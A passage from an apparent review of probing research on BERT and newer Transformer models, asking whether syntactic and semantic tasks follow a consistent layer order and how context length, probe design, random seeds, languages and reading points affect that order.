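BERT's design doesn't require this, because self-attention can connect the first and last words of a sentence in a single layer. BERT must have learned to process longer contexts in later layers. One possible reason is that a long stretch of text contains more words that the model could link by mistake. The model may also have to identify the phrases inside the stretch before it can connect the two ends.

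Context length is only the minimum amount of text an example needs, and many examples need more. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the entity "toronto" has a context length of 1, but "playoffs", the word that best shows it is a team, lies outside the span. This probably matters more for one-span tasks, because the context length of a two-span example already includes the words between the spans. An entity example and a dependency example with the same context length may therefore need different amounts of context.

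### How the lengths can reverse two tasks

The clearest case is dependencies and named entities. Dependencies have a lower expected layer than entities in every length range. But if the dependency examples are long (nine tokens or more) and the entity examples are short (three to five tokens), dependencies have the higher expected layer. Slobodkin and colleagues report a similar reversal between semantic roles and constituents.

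These invented expected layers show how the reversal works.

| Task | 3–5 tokens | 9 or more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency | 3 | 5 |
| Entity | 4 | 6 |

Suppose that the layers improve the score by the same number of points in all four cells. If half of each task's examples are short and half are long, the expected layer is 4 for dependencies and 5 for entities. Now suppose that 90% of the dependency examples are long and 90% of the entity examples are short:

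$$\text{dependency: } 0.1 \cdot 3 + 0.9 \cdot 5 = 4.8 \qquad \text{entity: } 0.9 \cdot 4 + 0.1 \cdot 6 = 4.2$$

Dependencies now seem to come later than entities, although BERT still handles them one layer earlier at either length. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It can occur here because BERT handles long dependencies (layer 5) later than short entities (layer 4).

The reversal can be consistent with the pipeline order. Tenney and colleagues placed entities after parsing in their summary, even though entities had a low expected layer. They explained the low value by saying that many entity examples need only limited context. The results by length range support this explanation, because dependencies come before entities of the same length, as in the summary.

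### How much each length counts

The example above assumed that the probe improves equally at every length. In practice, the expected layer gives more weight to lengths at which the probe improves more. This is easiest to derive if the score is accuracy.

Let $w_b$ be the share of a task's test examples in length range $b$, and let $\Delta_b^{(\ell)}$ be the change in accuracy on those examples when the probe gains layer $\ell$. Overall accuracy is the average over all examples, so its change at each layer is

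$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \sum_b w_b\, \Delta_b^{(\ell)}$$

The total gain for a range is the sum of its changes over all the layers above layer 0, $G_b = \sum_\ell \Delta_b^{(\ell)}$. Its expected layer is $E_b = \sum_\ell \ell\, \Delta_b^{(\ell)} / G_b$, so $\sum_\ell \ell\, \Delta_b^{(\ell)} = G_b E_b$. Putting these into the formula for the whole task gives

$$E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_\ell \Delta^{(\ell)}} = \frac{\sum_b w_b\, G_b\, E_b}{\sum_b w_b\, G_b}$$

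The overall expected layer is therefore an average of the expected layers for each range, weighted by the range's share of examples times its total gain. Suppose 80% of the examples are short and gain 5 points, while 20% are long and gain 40 points. The weights are then 4 and 8, so the long examples get two thirds of the total weight.

The equation is only approximate for micro-averaged F1, the score used in the 2019 study. The weight of a range then depends on the number of correct labels plus the number of labels the probe assigns, and the probe can assign a different number at each layer.

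Giving two tasks the same mix of lengths is therefore not enough to make their expected layers comparable. The four invented expected layers from earlier illustrate this if half of each task's examples are short and half are long, but the gains differ.

| Task | Gain, 3–5 tokens | Gain, 9 or more tokens | Overall expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | 5 | 30 | (5 · 3 + 30 · 5) / 35 ≈ 4.7 |
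| Entity | 20 | 5 | (20 · 4 + 5 · 6) / 25 = 4.4 |

Dependencies again score higher overall, even though the two tasks have the same mix of lengths and dependencies score lower in each length range. This could happen with real data if a probe can already label most short dependencies from layer 0, leaving little to gain, but needs the higher layers for long ones. A fair comparison has to calculate the gap between the tasks within each range before averaging.

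### The natural direct effect

Slobodkin and colleagues make this kind of comparison with the natural direct effect, a measure from causal analysis. For two tasks $s$ and $t$, it is the average change in the expected layer from switching task $s$ to task $t$ while keeping the mix of context lengths that $s$ has:

$$\mathrm{NDE}_{s \to t} = \sum_b P(b \mid s)\,\big(E_{t,b} - E_{s,b}\big)$$

Here $E_{t,b}$ is the expected layer of task $t$ for examples in range $b$, and $P(b \mid s)$ is the share of task $s$'s examples in that range. A positive value means that task $t$ comes later than task $s$ at the same lengths.

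In the first invented example, the overall gap with mostly long dependencies and mostly short entities was 4.2 − 4.8 = −0.6 layers. The natural direct effect of switching from dependencies to entities is

$$0.1 \cdot (4 - 3) + 0.9 \cdot (6 - 5) = 1$$

so entities come one layer later once the lengths match.

The result can depend on which task supplies the mix of lengths. If the long entities had an expected layer of 7 instead of 6, the gap would be one layer for short examples and two for long ones. The average gap would then be 1.9 layers with the lengths of the dependency examples and 1.1 with those of the entity examples. Both figures are correct, but a study that reports only one should state which task's lengths it used.

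When Slobodkin and colleagues controlled for length, one gap between two tasks grew more than 50-fold and another shrank by 86%. The 50-fold increase may matter less than it sounds, because a ratio can be very large when the original gap is close to zero. For example, a gap that grows from 0.02 layers to one layer has grown 50-fold, but 0.02 layers was already too small to order the tasks. The 86% reduction is more worrying for the pipeline claim if the original gap was large, since it would cut a gap of two layers to about 0.3.

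The method needs examples of both tasks in every range it uses. Few names are nine or more words long, so the expected layer for long entities may be based on few examples. If the probe also gains little on them, the formula divides by a small and uncertain total, and chance could change the result a lot. This error carries over into the natural direct effect, where it has a large weight if the mix contains many long examples.

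Parts of speech are an extreme case because they share no span length with dependencies. In edge probing, the marked span for a part of speech is always a single token, while a dependency always covers at least two. The two tasks could be compared only within a range of lengths that includes both one and two tokens.

### 196 possible rankings

Slobodkin and colleagues also found that a researcher could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by choosing the mix of context lengths. That is about 4% of the 7! = 5,040 possible rankings.

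If four of the seven tasks had a fixed order among themselves and the other three could go anywhere, 5,040/24 = 210 rankings would be possible. Choosing the lengths allows roughly as much freedom. Most of the 5,040 rankings are still impossible, but too many are possible for a single order to count as a fact about BERT regardless of the examples.

The count includes rankings that need extreme mixes, such as one in which every dependency example is long and every entity example is short. It measures how many rankings a researcher could produce by selecting examples, not how many would appear across different samples of ordinary text. It also gives the same weight to two tasks that swap places by a hundredth of a layer as to two that swap by several layers.

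Some change is still likely. Longer sentences put more words between a verb and its subject, or between a pronoun and the name it refers to, but do not make the names longer. Moving from short messages to legal documents could therefore raise the expected layers of dependencies and coreference while leaving the expected layer of entities almost unchanged.

A task's overall expected layer is a weighted average of its values for each length range, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of those values as long as every range has a positive gain. This gives each task a band of possible expected layers. Two tasks keep their order under every mix of lengths unless their bands overlap, in which case the order can reverse.

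| Pair of tasks | What changing the lengths can do |
|---|---|
| Dependencies and entities | reverse the order |
| Constituents and semantic roles | reverse the order |
| Proto-roles and relations | reverse the order, because the bands overlap |
| Semantic roles and coreference | shrink the gap from notable to negligible |

Semantic roles and coreference, the last two steps of the pipeline order, are the pair that best keeps its order, though the size of the gap between them depends heavily on the examples. The reversal of proto-roles and relations does little to weaken the 2019 claim, since neither is in the five-task sequence. The reversal of constituents and semantic roles matters more, because it puts a task about meaning before one about syntax.

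At least some pairs must have a fixed order. If every pair of bands overlapped, all seven would share a region, and all 5,040 rankings would be possible.

The experiment does not test the claim that parts of speech come first. Their context length is always one token, so their band would be a single point. They could change places only with a task whose band reaches or extends below that point.

### Is length a confounder or part of the task?

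A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the result, so the two appear connected when they may not be. A mediator is affected by the cause and in turn affects the result. Slobodkin and colleagues call context length a mediator because the choice of task affects the lengths of the examples, and those lengths affect the layer measured for the task.

Unlike removing a confounder, which corrects a mistake, holding a mediator constant changes the question being answered. The uncontrolled gap shows whether BERT resolves coreference later than semantic roles in a given collection of text. The natural direct effect shows whether it would still do so if the examples had equal lengths. Both can be correct even when they have opposite signs.

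The 2019 claim is about kinds of linguistic knowledge, but a model that handled short stretches of text before long ones could produce a similar order without separate stages for syntax and meaning. This is a good case for treating length as a distortion, which would require researchers to compare examples of equal length before saying that BERT handles one kind of knowledge before another.

Some of the differences in length also come from the choice of corpus. Tenney and colleagues took five of their tasks from OntoNotes, dependencies from a collection of web text, and proto-roles and relations from two other datasets. If sentences are longer in one corpus than in another, the tasks will differ in context length for reasons unrelated to the tasks themselves. Length differences of this kind are a confounder, and controlling for them is clearly right.

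The opposing view is that a task counts as "higher" partly because it covers more text. Coreference links expressions across phrases and clauses, and examples limited to three to five tokens would leave out most of what makes it difficult. Older pipelines also worked from words to phrases to whole sentences. When introducing their study, Tenney and colleagues themselves described the lower layers as encoding more local syntax. If larger scope is part of what "higher" means, holding length constant removes some of the order that the study was designed to find.

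Each view supports a different claim. Differences in length are part of the evidence for the claim that BERT builds larger structures from smaller ones. But to show that BERT has separate stages for syntax and meaning, researchers need an order that remains when lengths are equal. The dependencies and entities meet that standard, but the five-task sequence as a whole has not yet met it.

The distance between linked words might explain why BERT forms phrases before it links them to the main verb, but a link's scope doesn't always match its length. In "The match ended in a goalless draw", an example from *Derivational Probing*, the main verb's links to "match" and "in" each cover only two words, counting the linked words themselves. The four links inside the phrases cover 2.75 words on average, and the longest, between "in" and "draw", covers four.

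If sentences of this kind are typical of their pattern, ordering the tasks by distance would give the opposite of what the study found. One example isn't enough to tell, because longer subjects put more words between subject and verb. A direct test would compare links of equal length, such as "The" with "match" and "match" with "ended". If the links to the main verb still came at later layers, the order would depend on the size of the grammatical structure and not just on the number of words.

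The study's GPT-2 results also limit the length explanation. They showed no clear order on the same kinds of sentences, so a difference in length does not produce a difference in depth in every model.

Context length may not be the only property of the examples that affects the order. Slobodkin and colleagues chose it as a test case for a wider problem, and their method would work for other properties too. For instance, a coreference dataset with more pronouns and fewer repeated names might have a higher expected layer even if the context lengths stayed the same.

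## Does the order hold across random seeds, sentences, languages and models?

If BERT processes linguistic properties in a consistent order across its layers, that order should stay the same with new tasks, a retrained probe and different sentences. It should also appear in other languages and newer models if it holds for language models in general. Jawahar and colleagues made the broadest claim about the order, placing surface information in BERT's lower layers, syntax in the middle layers and meaning in the upper layers.

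### Ten tasks about whole sentences

In all ten tasks, Jawahar and colleagues gave their probes a single vector per sentence, taken from the special token that BERT adds at the start of every text. For comparison, they probed a copy of BERT with random weights.

The table shows the layer where each probe was most accurate. The last two columns, calculated from the probes' results, show the layer where BERT had its largest lead over the random copy, and the first layer to reach half of the improvement in accuracy between layer 1 and the best layer.

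| Task | Group | Best layer | Largest lead over random copy | Half of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Presence of particular words | surface | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | syntactic | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | syntactic | 7 | 9 and 10 | 5 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | syntactic | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Tense of the main verb | semantic | 9 | 9 | 3 |
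| Number of the subject | semantic | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Number of the object | semantic | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| A noun or verb replaced at random | semantic | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Two joined clauses swapped | semantic | 9 | 9 | 6 |

The re-analysis by Niu and colleagues showed that the best layers order syntax and semantics only weakly. The other two columns don't separate them either. Layer 9 has the largest lead, or shares it, for two of the three syntactic tasks and three of the five semantic ones. The halfway layer averages 3.7 for syntactic tasks and 4.0 for semantic tasks. (The odd value for the object's number arises because the random copy scored only 50% at layer 1, compared with 60% to 64% at the other layers.)

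Niu and colleagues also tried giving each task a different layer, choosing the assignment with the highest product of accuracies. The rank correlation with the three groups fell from 0.596 to 0.455 for all ten tasks, and from 0.269 to 0.049 without the surface tasks. Tense moved from layer 9 to layer 5, which lowered its accuracy by only half a percentage point. The assignment is artificial, since BERT need not reserve a layer for one task, but it shows that these scores only loosely determine a task's position.

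The surface tasks do differ from the others, partly because the upper layers lose information. Accuracy for sentence length falls from 96.2% at layer 3 to 69.5% at layer 12, while the random copy still reaches 90.9% at layer 12. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that training makes BERT store more complex information at the expense of basic features like this one.

Their choice to probe the start token's vector also affects the results. Subject number is a property of one noun, so a probe can read it from the start token only after self-attention has copied it there. Lasri and colleagues could read number from nouns almost perfectly at every layer, whereas here the subject's number is most readable at layer 6. The best layer may therefore show when a property reaches the start token, which can be long after a probe could read it from other tokens.

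Two other experiments in the same study put syntax at different depths. In one, Jawahar and colleagues grouped the vectors of 3,000 phrases and 500 other spans by similarity, without using the phrase labels. The groups matched the phrase types best at layer 1, the bottom layer, where they scored 0.38 out of a possible 1. The score fell to 0.19 by layer 12.

In the other, a probe had to predict from a masked verb's vector whether the verb was singular or plural. The best layer was 8 when up to two nouns of the opposite number stood between subject and verb, and 9 when there were three or four. Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT needs deeper layers for long-distance agreement, but the best layer moved by only one, and with four intervening nouns the probe was right just 49% of the time at its best layer.

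### GridLoc

All of these scores average over the test sentences, so they cannot show whether different sentences rely on different layers. Niu and colleagues designed a probe called GridLoc to find out. It works as follows:

1. The frozen BERT-base model turns a sentence into a grid of vectors, one for each token at each layer.
2. Within each layer, a recurrent network reads the vectors and gives each token a weight. The weights in a layer add up to one.
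3. GridLoc averages the tokens using these weights, which leaves one vector per layer.
4. It calculates a weight for each layer from that layer's averaged vector, then averages the layers.
5. A small neural network predicts the label from the result.

If $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $H^{(\ell)}$ stands for all the vectors of that layer, the two averages are

$$\hat{h}^{(\ell)} = \sum_t a_t^{(\ell)} h_t^{(\ell)}, \qquad a^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(w_{\mathrm{token}} \cdot \mathrm{RNN}(H^{(\ell)})\big)$$

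$$\tilde{h} = \sum_\ell b^{(\ell)} \hat{h}^{(\ell)}, \qquad b = \mathrm{softmax}\big(w_{\mathrm{layer}} \cdot \hat{h}^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Both sets of weights depend on the sentence, unlike those in scalar mixing. If half the sentences needed layer 4 and the other half layer 10, a scalar mix could have a centre of gravity of 7, even though no sentence needed layer 7.

Niu and colleagues applied GridLoc to the same ten tasks. They trained it with 20 random seeds and recorded the layer weights after each of 30 epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 600 results per task. The rank correlation between the layer with the highest weight and the three groups was 0.503, but it fell to 0.134 when the surface tasks were left out.

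The weak order of syntax and semantics is therefore unlikely to come from one unlucky seed. But the 600 results are not independent, because each training run produced 30 of them. Results from early in a run may also add noise, since the weights in one run settled only after about 15 epochs. More training runs cannot make up for having only eight syntactic and semantic tasks, three of which arguably belong in the other group.

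GridLoc's layer weights may be sensitive to vector length, as mixing weights are. Length also affects GridLoc's weights directly, because GridLoc calculates them from the vectors. If a vector doubles in length without changing direction, the number that enters the softmax doubles too. This may matter little for BERT, whose vectors have similar lengths at every layer.

The recurrent network also gives GridLoc more capacity than a simple probe. The network reads the whole sentence before choosing a token, so it might itself identify the subject at a layer where BERT has not.

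### Variation between sentences and seeds

The next table shows how much the highest-weighted layer varied between sentences, as a standard deviation in layers, and which token usually got the most weight.

| Task | Spread between sentences | Token with the most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 1.47 | the special token at the start |
| Presence of particular words | 0.79 | the word in question |
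| Depth of the syntax tree | 0.58 | changes from layer to layer |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 1.03 | the first one or two words |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 1.95 | the swapped words |
| Tense of the main verb | 2.36 | the verb or its ending |
| Number of the subject | 1.19 | the subject noun or its ending |
| Number of the object | 0.90 | the object noun or its ending |
| A noun or verb replaced at random | 1.59 | the replaced word |
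| Two joined clauses swapped | 0.95 | the conjunction |

Niu and colleagues write that all but two tasks vary by at least one layer, but four of the ten values in their table are below one. A spread of one or two layers is still large compared with the differences between tasks, since seven of the eight syntactic and semantic tasks have their best layer between 6 and 9.

Some of this variation comes from the probe, not from BERT. In the task with swapped words, the spread was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another. The first seed produced a cluster of sentences with their highest weight at layer 12, and the second did not. If BERT processed the sentences at different layers, the same ones should stand out with every seed.

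The spread may also arise because several layers work about equally well for the probe. Tense has the largest spread, and its accuracy is almost the same from layer 6 to layer 11, so small random differences in training could determine which layer gets the most weight. Flat accuracy cannot fully explain the spread, though, because the object's number is also about equally readable at many layers, yet its spread is below one.

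The choice of token was much more stable. In nine of the ten tasks, GridLoc focused on the same token at almost every layer, usually the word that determines the answer. Niu and colleagues consider these token positions a stronger regularity than the layers. But the positions mainly show where the evidence is in the sentence, not when BERT processes it. GridLoc also applies the same recurrent network to every layer, which may make it more likely to pick the same token at each one.

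### Tree depth

The exception is the task of predicting syntax tree depth, where GridLoc gave the most weight to different tokens at different layers. Prepositions had their highest weight at layer 3.2 on average, verbs at 5.0, pronouns at 6.7, punctuation marks at 7.2 and nouns at 7.3. Niu and colleagues see this as evidence against the pipeline, because different parts of speech belong to the same pipeline step but appear at different layers.

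They also argue that the probe cannot simply have learned parts of speech from its training labels, since those labels gave only the depth of the tree. That is reasonable, but prepositions are a small set of common words, and a probe could recognise many of them without knowing their part of speech.

A high weight at layer 3 also shows only that the vectors of prepositions at that layer helped the probe predict tree depth. The probe might use them because prepositions often introduce a phrase inside another phrase, which makes the tree deeper. BERT could identify a word as a preposition at a quite different layer. Niu and colleagues say that the connection between these weights and tree depth is unclear.

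### Dutch and multilingual BERT

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* tests the order on Dutch texts, comparing BERTje, a Dutch BERT, with multilingual BERT. The researchers probed for parts of speech, dependencies, entities and coreference, using both single layers and cumulative mixes of layers. They concluded that the models roughly follow the order found in English, which they give as parts of speech, entities, dependencies and coreference.

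This supports the sequence from parts of speech to dependencies to coreference, but the place of entities is less certain. Tenney and colleagues put entities after parsing in their summary. In the Dutch study, accuracy for entities stayed between 97.9% and 99.1% at every layer, so their position depends on differences of about one example in a hundred. The researchers also judged the order from the scores and weights at each layer, without a statistical test.

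Context length may also explain some of the order. The coreference examples could link expressions in different sentences, within a limit of 512 tokens, while an entity is usually a few words long. In the dependency examples, the probe received the whole phrase attached to a word, such as "A small child" with "plays". So tasks later in the order tended to involve more text, which is the pattern Slobodkin and colleagues warned about.

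The mixing weights for parts of speech and dependencies followed mostly the same curves on Wikipedia articles as on news reports. But in every task, the weights of multilingual BERT peaked at a lower layer than those of BERTje. The researchers suggest that a model with many languages and a large shared vocabulary may have to start turning its vectors back into specific tokens earlier.

Tasks can therefore appear in the same order in two models, but each at a different layer. The order may also differ between models, as Kunz and Kuhlmann found with seven monolingual BERT models.

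### Different parts of speech at different layers

The Dutch study also shows that part-of-speech tagging does not happen at a single layer. It examined the 26 probes that each read one layer of BERTje or multilingual BERT. All 26 tagged the same 85% of the test words correctly, so the study focused on the remaining 1,720.

For closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, scores on these difficult words rose over the first six layers and then stayed about level. Among open classes, which readily gain new words, the probes identified nouns early, while scores for verbs kept improving for more layers. Scores for adjectives and adverbs declined in the upper layers, where the probes more often misclassified nouns as adjectives.

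The predicted label for a single word could change back and forth between layers. BERTje's probes labelled the adjective "Duitstalig" ("German-language") as a proper noun at layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, but correctly at all other layers, including layer 6. Each layer has its own probe, so some of these changes may be accidents of training. The researchers suggest that the error may have occurred because the word is similar in meaning to a proper noun.

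In both these results and GridLoc's, parts of speech do not all peak at the same layer, but the order differs. Nouns peak before verbs in the Dutch study and well after them in GridLoc's tree-depth task. The Dutch study measures how well a probe can label a word, while GridLoc's task measures how useful the word is for predicting tree depth, so neither shows a general order in which BERT recognises parts of speech.

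### Newer models

Most of the evidence still comes from English and from BERT. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on syntax in Transformer language models. Of these, 69% dealt only with English, and BERT and its variants accounted for 58% of the results. Among the 56 probing studies that reported where syntax was strongest, the middle layers were the most common location. Graichen and colleagues describe a gradual, overlapping change across the layers rather than a strict pipeline.

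This agreement is loose, because "middle" can include a wide range of layers, and the reviewers note that studies draw the line between middle and upper layers differently. Fayyaz and colleagues' results for XLNet and ELECTRA show that even models similar to BERT can encode linguistic information at different depths. Li and Subramani cite evidence that the more recent Llama and OLMo move from surface features to abstract ones earlier than older models.

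Liu and colleagues found their pattern of early function words in all five models they tested, from BERT to Llama, which makes it the broadest evidence for early syntax. For the models that process text from left to right, they entered each text twice and measured only the second copy, so that its tokens had access to the whole text. They tested only English, and they removed magnets only from BERT.

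Those removals also separate syntax from semantics less cleanly at layer 1 than the overall result suggests. Removing the repelling magnets there cut sentiment accuracy from 94.9% to 61.1%, while random removals cut it to 77.9%. The effect on tagging was still much larger, with accuracy at 6.8% compared with 74.0% after random removals.

### Where to read a layer

Researchers usually probe the output of a whole layer, but a layer consists of several steps. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) read the vectors at eight points inside each layer of nine Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models. They averaged the vectors over all tokens in a text and trained linear probes on 24 text-classification tasks in 31 languages.

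The best depth was about 70% of the way up the Qwen3 models and about halfway up Llama3 and Gemma3. The best reading point was usually just after the second normalisation step, which rescales the vectors before they enter the feed-forward network. The following figures are averages over the nine models, calculated from Odonnat and colleagues' results.

| Where the probe reads | Gain over the output of the last layer |
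|---|---|
| Output of the layer at 60% depth | 0.5 points |
| After the second normalisation in the same layer | 2.4 points |

In these models, changing the reading point made a larger difference than moving from the last layer to one at 60% depth. Normalising a vector adds no information to it, so part of the gain may come from making the existing information easier for a linear probe to use.

The study has limited bearing on the pipeline order, because its tasks concern whole texts and have no labels for grammar or coreference. It also may not apply to BERT in the same way, because BERT normalises its vectors at the end of each layer, so a probe on a layer's output already reads normalised vectors. But the study suggests that layer numbers from different model families are hard to compare, even as percentages of depth, unless the probes read the same point in the layer.

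Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, also probed for syntax within layers. They trained structural probes after the attention step and after the feed-forward step in most of their models, which included BERT, GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. They scored 42 kinds of dependency separately.

The probes recovered some kinds of link much better than others. They did well on fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries, but badly on links between a main clause and an adverbial clause, such as one beginning with "because". In BERT-base, three measures accounted for 74% of the differences between kinds: the average distance between the linked words, how much that distance varied, and how diverse the head words were. The same factors mattered in all five main models.

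Probes recovered long links better from BERT's deeper layers. Vigneaux and colleagues take this as support for the bottom-up order in *Derivational Probing*, but it fits equally well with BERT processing short links before long ones. They trained only one probe at each reading point, so their results do not show how much the scores would change with another seed.
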